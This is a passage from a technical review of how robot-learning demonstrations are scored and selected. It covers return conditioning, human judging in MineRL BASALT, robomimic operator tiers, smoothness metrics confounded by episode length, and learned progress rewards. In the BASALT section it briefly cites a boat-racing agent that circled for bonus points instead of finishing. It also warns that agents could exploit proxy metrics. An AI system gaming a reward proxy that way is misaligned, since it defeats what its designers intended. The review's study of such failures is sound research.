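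Return-conditioned learning, the method they study, is a close relative of selection. It trains on all the demonstrations with each one's return as an extra input, and at test time it asks the policy for the action that goes with a high return. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, they prove that the policy falls short of the return it was asked for by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

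where $H$ is the number of steps, $\epsilon$ is the largest probability that an action has something other than its usual result, and $\alpha$ is the share of demonstrations that reach the requested return (the smallest such share, if it varies with the starting state). A demanding target makes $\alpha$ small. Once the demonstrations that reach the target are as rare as accidents, they may be mostly accidents. Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive a similar bound for cloning the top fraction by return, which needs some high-return recordings for every state and learns from fewer examples.

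If $\epsilon$ is zero, luck no longer affects the bound. The theorem still allows random starting positions, so a simulator that always responds the same way to the same commands meets the condition. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, note that most benchmarks for learning from recorded data are deterministic or nearly so, which hides the problem. They add that a task can behave randomly because the agent cannot see everything that matters. The hidden weight in the bin-tucking task had this effect.

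Paster and colleagues tested return conditioning in a small gambling game with a safe action that always pays 1. One of the gambles also sometimes pays 1, but it loses 2.5 on average. A third of the demonstrations that earned exactly 1 had taken this gamble, so a policy cloned from them averages −0.17, however much data it has. In their experiment, a return-conditioned policy averaged −0.02 at best. They then grouped demonstrations by behavior, keeping the groups independent of how chance events turned out, and replaced each demonstration's return with its group's average. This raised the policy's score to the maximum of 1 in the gambling game, and from 0.57 to 0.81, out of a possible 1, in the puzzle game 2048.

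The group average estimates the true quality that the selection formulas assume. In the example with 100 people, the average is 2 for the safe action and about 1 for the gamble, so selection keeps the right demonstrations. But the estimate needs many attempts at the same behavior. If only five people had gambled, there would have been an 8% chance of two or more winning, which would have made the average for gambling at least 4. An experimenter judging a trained policy avoids this problem by running the policy hundreds of times. Success is therefore a much better measure of a policy than of a single recording.

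### When people have to judge the outcome

A return requires a reward function, and for some tasks nobody can write a good one. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest with four such tasks in the video game Minecraft. Entrants trained agents to find a cave, to make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, to build a pen in a village and lead a pair of animals into it, and to build a house in the style of the village without damaging anything. Each task came with a paragraph of English and no reward function. The organizers argued that any hard-coded reward for a realistic task is at best a rough proxy. They cited an agent trained to play a boat-racing game, which learned to circle forever collecting bonus points instead of finishing the race.

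A human judge read the task description, watched videos of two agents starting in the same world, and chose the one that did the task better. TrueSkill, a rating system for competitive games, converted these choices into a score for each agent. The score shows how an agent ranks relative to the others in the pool. It can be used to select the top fraction, but it gives no natural threshold for good enough performance.

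Human judgments are also an uneven measure. Shah and colleagues expected that judges would not always agree about the same pair, and that some might give weight to unimportant features. In the 2021 contest, 80% of comparisons ended in a draw. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2022 the figure was between 27% and 44%, depending on the task. The agents had improved by then, but the organizers had also switched from hired contractors to online crowd workers and asked for a written reason with every choice, so the cause of the drop is unclear. The 2022 scores separated the extremes well, but several teams finished within a tenth of a point of the behavioral cloning baseline. Two human experts scored 2.43 and 2.17, the best program 0.73, the baseline −0.32 and a random agent −1.35.

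The demonstrations that entrants could learn from had no such scores. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023) describes 13,928 videos of people doing the four tasks, 95% of them marked as successes. A success means that the player ended the episode deliberately instead of dying or running out of time, so an ugly waterfall gets the same mark as a beautiful one. The dataset also contains 3,049 human comparisons, but they cover 17 agents and human experts, not the demonstrations. Those comparisons took 273 hours. At the same pace, placing every demonstration in two comparisons would take about 1,250 hours, more than three times the length of the recordings.

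A yes-or-no check can miss large differences in quality. The winning program of 2022 made waterfalls about as often as the human players, but judges rated it well below them on its choice of location and the quality of its picture. The paper also examines simple substitutes for judgment, such as episode length and the number of clicks that place blocks. It recommends using them to monitor training but warns against optimizing them, because an agent could easily exploit them.

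### Labels of operator skill

Robot manipulation usually has the opposite problem, because a simulator can check the outcome but every recorded demonstration passes. The best-known example is robomimic, a benchmark that Mandlekar and colleagues released in 2021. Its multi-human data contain 300 successful demonstrations for each of four tasks. Six people in different places controlled simulated robot arms with their smartphones while watching a video stream. The researchers sorted them into three tiers of two people each, called better, okay and worse. For the three single-arm tasks, each person recorded 50 demonstrations. For the fourth task, which needs two arms, the operators worked in pairs and recorded 50 demonstrations for each of six pairings of tiers.

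Each operator has a single tier, which applies to all 50 of that operator's recordings. On the nut-and-rod task, demonstrations averaged 185 time steps in the better tier, 265 in the okay tier and 357 in the worse tier. The standard deviation in the worse tier was 150, so a fairly quick recording by a worse-tier operator took about as long as a typical one from the better tier, but sorting by tier still puts the quick recording at the bottom.

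Mandlekar and colleagues trained policies on different combinations of the tiers to see how much the tiers mattered. The table gives success rates in percent for behavior cloning with and without memory.

| Training data | Can, plain | Can, memory | Nut, plain | Nut, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse (100) | 56.7 | 92.0 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| Okay (100) | 72.0 | 95.3 | 27.3 | 45.3 |
| Better (100) | 83.3 | 99.3 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
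| Worse and better (200) | 76.0 | 100.0 | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| Okay and better (200) | 90.7 | 100.0 | 56.7 | 74.0 |
| All three (300) | 86.0 | 100.0 | 52.7 | 78.0 |

When each tier trains a policy alone, the skill labels predict the order of the results every time. They are much less useful for deciding which demonstrations to keep from the full set. Keeping only the better tier, instead of all 300 demonstrations, raised plain cloning on the nut task by 6 points but lowered the policy with memory by 12. When 100 demonstrations were added to the better tier, the policy with memory did about as well with the okay operators' demonstrations (74.0%) as with the worse operators' (73.3%), while plain cloning did 10 points better with the okay operators'. The skill labels were the same for both policies, so the difference came from the policies.

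These numbers are best read as comparisons. Each is an average over three training runs, and for each run the researchers reported the best of 40 evaluations, each with 50 rollouts. Picking the best of many noisy evaluations makes all the rates somewhat too high. Success rates have also risen since 2021. Sojib and colleagues trained diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, on the same data. With object positions as input, the policy trained on the full nut dataset succeeded in 87% of rollouts and the one trained on the best half by operator tier succeeded in 85%, a difference within the spread between training runs.

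Selecting demonstrations by label helped far more on a second dataset with the same tasks and tiers, recorded by 15 non-expert users. Keeping the best half raised success from 31% to 71% on the can task and from 44% to 73% on the nut task. Those recordings were longer and contained more trial and error, which probably explains the larger gain.

*What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) notes that researchers typically validate a quality score by how accurately it detects labeled flaws, and seldom by the performance of the resulting policy. Sojib and colleagues did both. They scored the tiers 3, 2 and 1 and averaged the scores over the demonstrations each method kept. On the nut task, two earlier methods selected halves with nearly the same average label, 2.34 and 2.30, but the policies trained on them succeeded in 89% and 77% of rollouts. Training on the unfiltered set,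 with an average label of about 2, gave 87%. Agia and colleagues likewise found on robomimic that the method whose selected demonstrations had the highest average label did not produce the best policies.

Outcomes can distinguish between demonstrations when some of them fail. Mandlekar and colleagues had one experienced operator record two attempts from each of 100 starting positions of a can, one that placed it correctly and one that tossed it out of reach. A success check separates the two kinds perfectly. Policies with memory, trained by behavior cloning on all 200 recordings, succeeded 70% of the time, while the same method was nearly perfect when trained on 100 good demonstrations from another set. Three reinforcement learning methods that received the success signal as a reward reached only 6%, 45% and 75%, so an accurate outcome label did not guarantee a good policy.

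### The effect on the trained policy

The effect of a demonstration is the change in performance that it causes. If $\pi_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the policy cloned from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, the effect of demonstration $\tau_i$ is

$$v_i=J(\pi_{\mathcal{D}})-J(\pi_{\mathcal{D}\setminus\{\tau_i\}})$$

A positive value means the policy is better with the demonstration than without it. Of the three kinds of ground truth, this one is closest to what a team wants from selection. It still depends on an outcome measure, because $J$ is the average return of the policy's rollouts. Averaging over many rollouts, however, removes most of the luck.

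The effect of a demonstration depends on what else is in the dataset, whereas the outcome and the label are fixed properties of the recording. If a dataset contains two identical demonstrations of a rare but necessary recovery, removing either one may change almost nothing, so each has an effect near zero, but removing both could ruin the policy. The effect also depends on the test conditions. In the bin-tucking task, the sliding demonstrations became harmful once the weight had shifted.

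Agia and colleagues built another real-robot task that shows how a flawless demonstration can harm a policy. The robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. The training set had equal numbers of each method, but horizontal pulls appeared more often against a white background. When tested against white, the policy often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, which then fell, and it succeeded only 44% of the time. A person rating a recording of a horizontal pull against white would have no reason to mark it down, because the action is competent and successful. The harm came from how often the method and the background occurred together across the dataset.

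Directly measuring each demonstration's effect on the success rate is rarely practical. If removing one of 300 demonstrations lowers the success rate from 80% to 79.5%, reducing the standard error to half of that difference would take about 51,000 rollouts of each policy. Covering all 300 demonstrations would take about 15 million rollouts and 300 extra training runs, without accounting for variation between training runs on identical data. Researchers therefore estimate the effect, and the estimate is a proxy score with its own errors.

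## Hand-written quality measures and what they respond to

Hand-written formulas take the least computation of any way to estimate a demonstration's value, because they use only the recording and need no trained policy or rollouts. Sojib and colleagues ranked 300 demonstrations with one such formula in about 10 seconds, while two methods that train models took five and six hours. Each formula encodes a guess about what skilled work looks like, but several respond mostly to something other than skill.

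### How the measures work

Path length and jerk use only the gripper's position $x_t$ at each time step:

$$\text{path}=\sum_t \lVert x_{t+1}-x_t\rVert,\qquad \text{jerk}=\operatorname*{mean}_t\,\frac{\lVert x_{t+3}-3x_{t+2}+3x_{t+1}-x_t\rVert}{\Delta t^3}$$

Scoring recordings by path length assumes skilled operators take direct routes. Sojib and colleagues argue that path length also depends on where the object starts, which varies between equally good recordings. Scoring by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, assumes skilled people speed up and slow down gradually. Raw jerk favors slow movements, because playing the same motion at half speed divides its jerk by eight. In *On the analysis of movement smoothness*, Balasubramanian, Melendez-Calderon and colleagues (2015) argue that a valid smoothness measure must not depend on a movement's size or duration, a test that the common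 unnormalized jerk measures fail.

Spectral arc length (SAL) comes from rehabilitation research, where clinicians use smoothness to track how patients' arm movements recover after a stroke. Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, adapted it to robot demonstrations. They take the gripper's speed over time, split it into frequencies with a Fourier transform, and measure the length of the curve that the logarithms of the amplitudes trace:

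$$\text{SAL}=-\sum_k\sqrt{\Delta f^2+\Delta L_k^2}$$

Here $\Delta f$ is the spacing between neighboring frequencies and $\Delta L_k$ is the change in log amplitude from one to the next. A motion made of a few clean strokes has a spectrum that falls off smoothly, so the curve is short and the score is close to zero. Hesitations and small corrections make the curve longer and the score more negative.

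Kulkarni and colleagues also introduced trajectory-envelope distance (TED), which compares a recording with a smoothed copy of itself. TED cuts the recording wherever the gripper makes or breaks contact and fits each piece with a Bézier curve, a smooth curve defined by a few control points. It then aligns the recording with the curve in time and averages the gap between them in position and rotation. A small gap is a good score. Cutting at contacts keeps the sudden stop at a grasp from counting as clumsiness, and any remaining deviation is treated as the operator's wobble.

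Sojib and colleagues proposed a score that sums the power spectral density (PSD) of the gripper's position, or the signal's power at each frequency. They expected oscillations and corrections to add power at high frequencies, so a lower total is better.

Other measures compare recordings with each other. A nearest-neighbor score reduces each demonstration to summary statistics, such as the mean and spread of its states and actions, and measures its distance from the most similar demonstrations. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, uses similar statistics, and trajectory alignment compares a recording's average state with that of a reference set. All three rely on good demonstrations resembling one another or a set already known to be good. Gripper timing targets a single known fault. It scores a demonstration higher the later the gripper first opens after closing, on the assumption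 that a bad demonstration drops the object early.

Smoothness also depends on the task. Balasubramanian and colleagues point out that even healthy people can show a sharp dip in speed when a reach must pass through a set point. A smoothness score comparing demonstrations of different tasks would count such a dip as poor skill.

### The case for smoothness

Kulkarni and colleagues call their framework RINSE and base it on two results from the study of human movement. Skilled reaching tends to minimize jerk, and the noise in muscle commands grows with their size, so people who make large corrections also move less steadily. They connect this to cloning through the squared-error loss, which splits into two parts:

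$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\pi(s)-a\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\pi(s)-\mu(s)\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{Var}(a\mid s)]$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the average action that the demonstrators took in state $s$. Training can shrink the first part, but no policy can remove the second, which measures how much the demonstrators' actions vary. If a share $\alpha$ of the data is clean, with variance $\sigma_c^2$, and the rest is noisy, with variance $\sigma_n^2$, the second part equals $\alpha\sigma_c^2+(1-\alpha)\sigma_n^2$. Keeping only the clean data lowers it to $\sigma_c^2$.

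This formula assumes that clean and noisy operators take the same action on average. Under that assumption, shaky operators' actions scatter around the right one, and filtering makes the right action easier to learn from limited data. An operator who does something different, such as letting go too soon, shifts the average, though the motion may still be perfectly smooth.

The experiments support smoothness as a quality measure. On a two-arm task from the robomimic benchmark, a policy trained on the 50 demonstrations that SAL ranked highest out of 300 succeeded in 55% of rollouts, against 39% for the full set. On the nut task, training on the top 50 of 300 by TED gave 75% success, against 76% for all 300. Among the 100 nut demonstrations in the better skill tier, the top half by TED gave 82% and the bottom half 47%, so TED scores captured useful differences among demonstrations with the same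 skill label. On a real robot pushing a block, the top 100 of 200 by TED gave 88%, the full set gave 68%, and random sets of 100 averaged 59%. Each real-robot policy ran only 25 times, so the lead over the full set is five rollouts.

RINSE scores also ranked three ways of recording demonstrations in the same order as policy success did, with guiding the arm by hand first and steering it with a desktop controller last. Kulkarni and colleagues also inserted their scores into Re-Mix, an algorithm that learns how heavily to weight different datasets, and the resulting weights correlated at 0.89 or more with those of plain Re-Mix. This is weak evidence for the scores, because the two versions are mostly the same algorithm and would probably agree even if the scores added little.

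The largest gains came from demonstrations by untrained people. On the recordings by 15 non-expert users, training on the best half by PSD gave success rates of 86% on the can task and 79% on the nut task, beating both selection by operator tier and the unselected data. Unlike selection by tier, selection by PSD can drop a skilled person's bad attempts and keep an unskilled person's good ones. Sojib and colleagues also had five older adults at a retirement facility teach a robot to open a microwave. Fine-tuning an existing general-purpose policy on all of a participant's demonstrations gave an average success rate of 15%, while using the best 60% by PSD gave 38%, from 20 rollouts per participant.

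RINSE assumes that failed demonstrations have already been removed, and Kulkarni and colleagues describe smoothness as necessary but not sufficient for quality. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for verifying robot behavior, likewise notes that a smooth trajectory can fail the task and a jerky one can succeed, so task success must be checked separately.

### Episode length as a shortcut

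Xu and colleagues showed that the PSD score contains almost no information about smoothness. A standard identity for Fourier transforms turns the total power over all frequencies into a sum over time:

$$W=T\sum_t\lVert x_t\rVert^2=T^2\,\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

Scrambling the order of the positions in a recording leaves $W$ unchanged, so a smooth motion and an erratic one through the same positions get the same score. $W$ reduces to the squared length of the recording times the average squared distance of the gripper from the coordinate origin. That average varies by only about 4% between demonstrations of the same task, so the score ranks demonstrations almost exactly by length. On the nut task, the rank correlation between the score and length was 0.999, and selecting by PSD and selecting by length gave the same 150 of 300 demonstrations. The gains on untrained users' data may therefore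 come mostly from keeping short recordings, which Sojib and colleagues did not include as a baseline.

SAL has a similar weakness in that it gives longer recordings worse scores. For a recording of $T$ steps, it sums the jumps in log amplitude over $T/2$ frequencies, including those that contain only faint noise, so a longer recording adds more terms. Balasubramanian and colleagues had already found that the original measure changed with duration, and they corrected it by ending the sum where the spectrum fades below a threshold. The RINSE formula has no such cutoff.

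*Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (Bassi, 2026) tested how much this matters on robomimic's operator tiers. The table gives each score's detection AUROC, first for all 200 demonstrations from the better and worse tiers, then for a subset with similar durations. The last column covers a separate set of machine-generated demonstrations of the can task, which all last 150 steps and are labeled by task success.

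| Score | Can, all | Can, similar length | Nut, all | Nut, similar length | Success, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode length alone | 0.957 | 0.485 | 0.936 | 0.407 | 0.500 |
| SAL | 0.952 | 0.628 | 0.898 | 0.480 | 0.454 |
| TED | 0.558 | 0.359 | 0.663 | 0.557 | 0.376 |
| Jerk | 0.584 | 0.896 | 0.431 | 0.896 | 0.706 |
| Path length | 0.783 | 0.429 | 0.931 | 0.887 | 0.421 |

On the can task, SAL distinguished the tiers with an AUROC of 0.952, but recording length alone gave 0.957. The worse operators took 304 steps on average and the better ones 143. Dividing SAL by the number of steps cut its AUROC to 0.582. Among demonstrations of similar length, SAL fell to 0.628, while jerk, the crude measure SAL was meant to improve on, rose to 0.896. The same reversal appeared on the nut task.

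The matched subsets are small. The one for the can task has 40 demonstrations, only seven of them from worse-tier operators, and the interval for SAL runs from 0.378 to 0.856. Those seven are also unusually quick for their operators, so they may not represent the tier. On both tasks, SAL fell and jerk rose as Bassi narrowed the range of durations, and this trend is more convincing than any single figure.

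Recording length can be a useful signal. Guo and colleagues measured how many worse-tier demonstrations it takes to match one better-tier demonstration. On the nut task, it took 1.55 when the policy had 25 seconds to finish and 1.11 when it had 100 seconds, so most of the difference between tiers was slowness. On the can task, the figures were 1.88 and 1.61, so most of the difference had another cause. A team that wants fast policies has good reason to prefer short recordings. Selecting by length does harm when the team believes it measures care or precision, or when length no longer correlates with quality.

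Preferring shorter demonstrations can favor failures. In robomimic's paired can demonstrations, tossing the can away took less time than placing it, so the successful recordings are longer. Ranking by shortness gave an AUROC of 0.194 for success, and path length gave 0.029, which means it ranked nearly every failure above nearly every success.

### Skill and success are different targets

Only 716 of the 3,900 machine-generated demonstrations of the can task were successes, so they tested the scores outside the setting that RINSE assumes. SAL was slightly worse than chance at identifying the successes, with an AUROC of 0.454. TED clearly tended to rank failures above successes, with an AUROC of 0.376. Jerk still worked, with an AUROC of 0.706.

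Bassi traced TED's inversion to how the robot fails. In one successful recording, the gripper descended, swung sideways and grasped, departing from the smooth curve for 84 of the 150 steps. In one failed recording, it departed from the curve only during the first 24 steps, then hovered while opening and closing on nothing. Hovering stays close to a smooth curve, so the failure got a better TED score (0.042) than the success (0.144). Jerk ranked the two recordings correctly because the successful motion was large but gradual, while the hovering was made up of tiny, abrupt movements. These two recordings illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is. Bassi also wrote the TED code from the published description, so it may differ from the original.

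Bassi then trained policies on the best half of the pool by each score. The first column of the next table shows average success for a behavior-cloning policy over ten seeds. The second shows the same for a diffusion policy over five seeds, which Bassi ran for only some conditions.

| Training data | Demonstrations | Behavior cloning (%) | Diffusion policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only (oracle) | 716 | 89.2 | 54.4 |
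| Unselected | 1,950 | 38.0 | 12.0 |
| Random half | 1,950 | 36.0 | 11.6 |
| Best half by jerk | 1,950 | 33.2 | 21.2 |
| Best half by SAL | 1,950 | 33.2 | not run |
| Best half by path length | 1,950 | 31.0 | not run |
| Best half by TED | 1,950 | 24.0 | 9.2 |

Behavior cloning scored 12 points lower with demonstrations selected by TED than with a random subset of the same size, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Selecting by SAL or jerk was indistinguishable from random selection. In an earlier run with five seeds, every score had appeared to do harm, but that pattern disappeared for SAL and jerk when Bassi doubled the number of seeds.

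The oracle's large lead is partly due to the experiment's cutoff. Only 716 demonstrations succeeded, so any half of the pool contains at least 1,234 failures (63%), even when selected by a perfect score. The oracle kept 18% of the pool, and no score was tested at a cutoff that strict, so poor scoring cannot explain the whole gap between 89.2% and the other results. The unselected condition also used 1,950 demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show how a policy trained on all 3,900 would have done.

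The effect of selecting by jerk depended on the policy. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.706 means that about 27% of the demonstrations in the half selected by jerk were successes, compared with 18% in the full pool. This improvement had no measurable effect on the behavior-cloning policy, but it raised the diffusion policy's success from 11.6% to 21.2%, a clear difference from random selection. TED came last with both policies, though its deficit with the diffusion policy was too small to distinguish from noise.

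Success rates were much lower with the diffusion policy in every condition. Bassi ruled out too little training as the cause, since the policies had stopped improving by the second half of their runs, but did not test whether the command format contributed. The policies issued commands as changes in position, which earlier research had found to handicap diffusion policies and help behavior cloning. Jerk's gain may depend on this format as well as on the type of policy, which is a reason to test jerk on other setups before relying on it.

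### Detecting bad demonstrations and choosing good training data

*What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, by Aarav Bedi, distinguishes between a score's ability to rank clean demonstrations above defective ones and the task performance of a policy trained on the demonstrations selected using that score.

The test used a task from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot manipulation. The robot had to pick up a bowl and put it on a plate. A scripted controller, rather than human operators, produced the demonstrations. Bedi collected 16 clean demonstrations and 64 in which the gripper opened partway through the lift and dropped the bowl. For each score, Bedi ranked all 80 and trained a small behavior-cloning network on the top 60. Bedi repeated the training with three seeds and ran each policy 30 times.

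The defective demonstrations ran to the 500-step time limit, while clean ones finished after about 325 steps. By Bedi's count, five of the seven scores relied on this difference. To remove it, Bedi cut every recording to its first 324 steps and recomputed the scores. The spread in the next table is the standard deviation across seeds.

| Selection | AUROC, full recordings | AUROC, first 324 steps | Policy success (%) |
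|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only (oracle) | | | 93.3 ± 0.0 |
| Smoothness and gripper timing combined | 1.000 | 0.761 | 91.1 ± 1.6 |
| Trajectory alignment | 1.000 | 0.638 | 90.0 ± 0.0 |
| Low action variance | 0.000 | 0.280 | 77.8 ± 12.6 |
| Smoothness | 0.979 | 0.447 | 63.3 ± 30.7 |
| Nearest neighbors | 1.000 | 0.712 | 58.9 ± 41.7 |
| Gripper timing | 0.957 | 0.804 | 13.3 ± 16.6 |
| Isolation forest | 1.000 | 0.440 | 3.3 ± 0.0 |
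| No selection | | | 3.3 ± 0.0 |

When demonstrations were equal in length, gripper timing was the best detector of defective ones, with an AUROC of 0.804, but the policy trained on the demonstrations it selected succeeded in only 13.3% of runs. Trajectory alignment had a lower AUROC of 0.638, but its policy succeeded in 90.0% of runs, close to the oracle's 93.3%. A score based on low action variance ranked clean demonstrations below defective ones more often than not, yet its policy succeeded in 77.8% of runs. The paper calls gripper timing's policy the worst, although the isolation forest's was worse.

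The share of clean data cannot explain why one policy failed and the other worked. Only 16 demonstrations were clean, so at least 44 of the 60 kept were defective under any ranking. Gripper timing's AUROC of 0.804 means that it put about 200 of the 1,024 clean-defective pairs in the wrong order. Any clean demonstration among the 20 discarded ranked below at least 45 defective ones, so gripper timing discarded at most four clean demonstrations and kept at least 12, unless many scores tied. By the same reasoning, trajectory alignment discarded at most seven and kept at least nine.

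Success must have depended largely on which defective demonstrations stayed. Bedi's explanation is that gripper timing kept those that dropped the bowl latest, while alignment removed those whose motion strayed furthest from normal. The study did not test this by swapping defective demonstrations between the two sets. It also does not explain how a policy can succeed nine times in ten when the bowl is dropped in at least 73% of its training demonstrations, given that 80% led to almost total failure. The policy may be near a tipping point, where removing a few particular demonstrations determines whether it holds on to the bowl.

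The nearest-neighbor result is consistent with one run at 0% and two near 90%, and the gripper-timing result with two runs near 0% and one at 37%. With three seeds each, the order of scores in the middle of the table is close to arbitrary. It is also uncertain how well the rankings by detection and by success agree. Bedi reports a rank correlation of −0.14, while the figures in the table give about 0.07. Both are near zero, but seven scores are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

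Alignment's strong result also depended on information that a real project would lack. The method compared each recording with the average of a set known to be clean, and the nearest-neighbor score and the isolation forest used clean reference sets too. Someone who had such a set could train on it directly. The result supports the narrower claim that detection accuracy does not determine how well the policy will perform, but it gives little reason to prefer alignment.

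Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, ran a companion test in a simpler simulator with 40% defective data. Every policy trained on 150 demonstrations, so differences in dataset size did not affect the comparison. When the defects were shaky motion, repeated detours or recordings cut short, the isolation forest detected them with an AUROC of 0.968. The policy trained on its selection succeeded in 71.3% of runs, compared with 55.3% for unselected data and 72.0% for the oracle. Smoothness was no better than chance at finding these defects, yet its policy reached 70.0%, possibly because three seeds are too few for a reliable comparison.

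When the defect was an early release, the isolation forest's AUROC fell to 0.543. Smoothness, at 0.244, tended to rank defective demonstrations above good ones. The policy trained on the data it selected did worse than one trained on unselected data, at 27.3% against 36.0%, though seed variation could account for that gap. Only the two scores that used the robot's states as well as its actions found the defect. Selecting by nearest neighbors, with an AUROC of 0.863, recovered about 12 of the 27 points between unselected data and the oracle, while selecting by alignment, at 0.762, recovered about one. Bedi argues that shaking averages out over many demonstrations, as the RINSE formula assumes, while an early release adds the same wrong action at the same stage every time.

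The action-variance score's results can depend heavily on its sign. In the companion test, high variance counted as good, but shaky demonstrations have high variance, so the score's AUROC was 0.000. With the sign reversed, it would have detected those defects perfectly. In the LIBERO test, Bedi used the opposite sign, with low variance counting as good. Whether varied actions reflect useful exploration or unsteady control depends on the dataset, and a team without labels cannot check which.

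### Scoring each phase separately

A dropped bowl is a fault in one part of the task, so it might help to score each part with whichever measure works best there. In *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help*, Bedi (2026) tested this on three LIBERO tasks with the same early-release fault, again keeping 60 of 80 demonstrations. One method applied a single score to the whole recording, and another applied a single score within each of four phases (approach, descent, lift and transport) and averaged the results. The method under test used trial training runs to choose a different score for each phase. The table gives average success in percent over five seeds.

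| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only (oracle) | 93.3 | 90.7 | 97.3 |
| One score, whole recording | 92.0 | 58.0 | 30.7 |
| One score, each phase | 91.3 | 83.3 | 48.0 |
| Best score for each phase | 86.0 | 78.0 | 22.7 |
| No selection | 10.7 | 64.0 | 13.3 |

Choosing scores by phase never gave the best result. Bedi's explanation is that only the lift contains the fault, so averaging its ranking with three irrelevant ones dilutes the signal. If the scores are normally distributed and the other three are pure noise, averaging cuts the signal to a quarter and the noise to a half. A detector with an AUROC of 0.80 would fall to about 0.66.

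Some of the paper's claims contradict its tables. The paper says that unselected data produced single-digit success on every task, but on Task 2 they gave 64.0%, more than selecting with a single score over the whole recording. It also says that no phase had the same best score on any two tasks, but in the tables every phase did. Gripper timing, for example, was best for the lift on Tasks 1 and 3. On Task 2 the score chosen for the lift was action variance, which contradicts the claim that a gripper-based score was always chosen for the lift and weakens the dilution account there. The differences between methods are also small compared with the variation between seeds. On Task 2, the five runs with a single score over the whole recording succeeded 90%, 3%, 0%, 97% and 100% of the time. The study supports the conclusion that selecting scores by phase showed no benefit on these tasks, but it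 does not show that the choices fail to transfer between tasks.

### Useful data lost in selection

A score can correctly identify skilled demonstrations and still leave the policy too little to learn from. Xu and colleagues ran the closest independent test of the setting RINSE assumes, using only successful human demonstrations. On the nut task, the 75 shortest of 300 demonstrations included 60 from the better tier and three from the worse tier. The policy trained on them succeeded in 63.0% of rollouts, compared with 62.5% for 75 random demonstrations with an ordinary mix of operators and 79.7% for all 300.

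This may be partly because short recordings contain fewer steps. The 75 shortest averaged 159 steps, against 269 for the full set, so they supplied about 12,000 training steps, while a random 75 would supply about 20,000. Selecting 75 demonstrations by SAL gave 63.3%, also no better than random, whereas RINSE's result was 72% with only 50 demonstrations. The two studies used different policies and inputs (camera images for RINSE, object positions for Xu and colleagues), and RINSE's robomimic tests had no random subset for comparison.

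Xu and colleagues adapted a variety score that favors demonstrations with unusual paths, and it made the opposite error. Of the 75 demonstrations it selected on the nut task, 51 came from the worse tier and two from the better. Success fell to 41.7%, lower than with any of the three random subsets they tried. Two selection procedures using another variety score kept the same number of demonstrations from each tier, but the resulting policies succeeded 47.0% and 58.0% of the time, so operator skill alone did not determine the result.

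With half of the data kept, selecting by low jerk gave 77.6% and, like selecting by length, beat random selection. With three-quarters kept, selecting by SAL gave 80.7%, compared with 76.3% for random selection and 79.7% for the full set. None of the scores beat training on the full set by more than the variation between seeds could explain.

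## Learned reward models as scores for demonstrations

A hand-written smoothness formula uses only the gripper's motion, so it cannot distinguish a folded shirt from a crumpled one. A learned reward model takes camera images, usually with a written description of the task, and estimates whether the task is done or how far along it is. It can make this estimate throughout a recording, so a team can score a single second and keep the good parts of a clumsy attempt. How well this works depends first on the labels the model learned from.

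### Where the training labels come from

The simplest label is success or failure. Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, trained classifiers to recognize success in camera images of a simulated robot arm. A label on a whole recording does not show when the success happened, so if every frame of a successful recording counts as a positive example, the classifier also learns to reward the opening frames, before the arm has done anything. They therefore labeled the frames of successful recordings 0 up to a chosen time and 1 after it. They labeled every frame of the remaining recordings 0, although some of those were successes too. To correct the wrong zeros, they split the data in two, trained a classifier on each half, and used each classifier's predictions as new labels for the other half, repeating the process several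 times.

Elapsed time gives a more detailed label with almost no extra work. In a successful recording, later frames are usually closer to completion, so frame 300 of 1,000 can get a progress label of 0.3. ReWiND, an earlier reward model, learns from these labels and from clips played backward, which teach it that progress can fall. But the labels are inconsistent because people work at different speeds. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SARM* that a fully flattened shirt can get any label from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how long the operator took to flatten it.

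Their solution is to have people mark where each stage of the task begins and ends. In one of their shirt-folding datasets, grabbing the shirt took 5% of the time on average, moving it to the center 5%, flattening 25%, folding 55% and putting it in the corner 10%. Let $\bar\alpha_k$ be the average share of stage $k$ and $P_{k-1}$ the sum of the shares of all earlier stages. A frame $t$ in a stage that runs from $s_k$ to $e_k$ then has the label

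$$y_t=P_{k-1}+\bar\alpha_k\,\frac{t-s_k}{e_k-s_k}$$

A flattened shirt now has the label 0.35 in every recording. SARM uses one network to predict the stage and another to predict progress within it. The labels still rise steadily within a stage, even while the operator pauses, so the model has to learn that a pause is not progress by seeing similar images with similar labels across many recordings.

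*WARP-RM* (Yu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) uses neither annotators nor a whole-task scale. It samples 32 frames from a successful recording as if playing it at a changing speed, sometimes in reverse, and trains a model to predict how much recorded time separates each frame from the first. On a new recording, the model's output works as a velocity, where 1 is the pace of the reference demonstrations, 0 is a stall, and a negative value means that the operator is undoing earlier work. *RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict how many seconds remain until the task is complete. The labels come from timestamps, so the team could use more than 7,000 hours of robot, simulated and human video.

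All these progress labels measure time in some form, so a high score partly reflects how fast the demonstrator worked. Recording length also explained most of what the smoothness scores detected, so it is an important baseline for learned scores.

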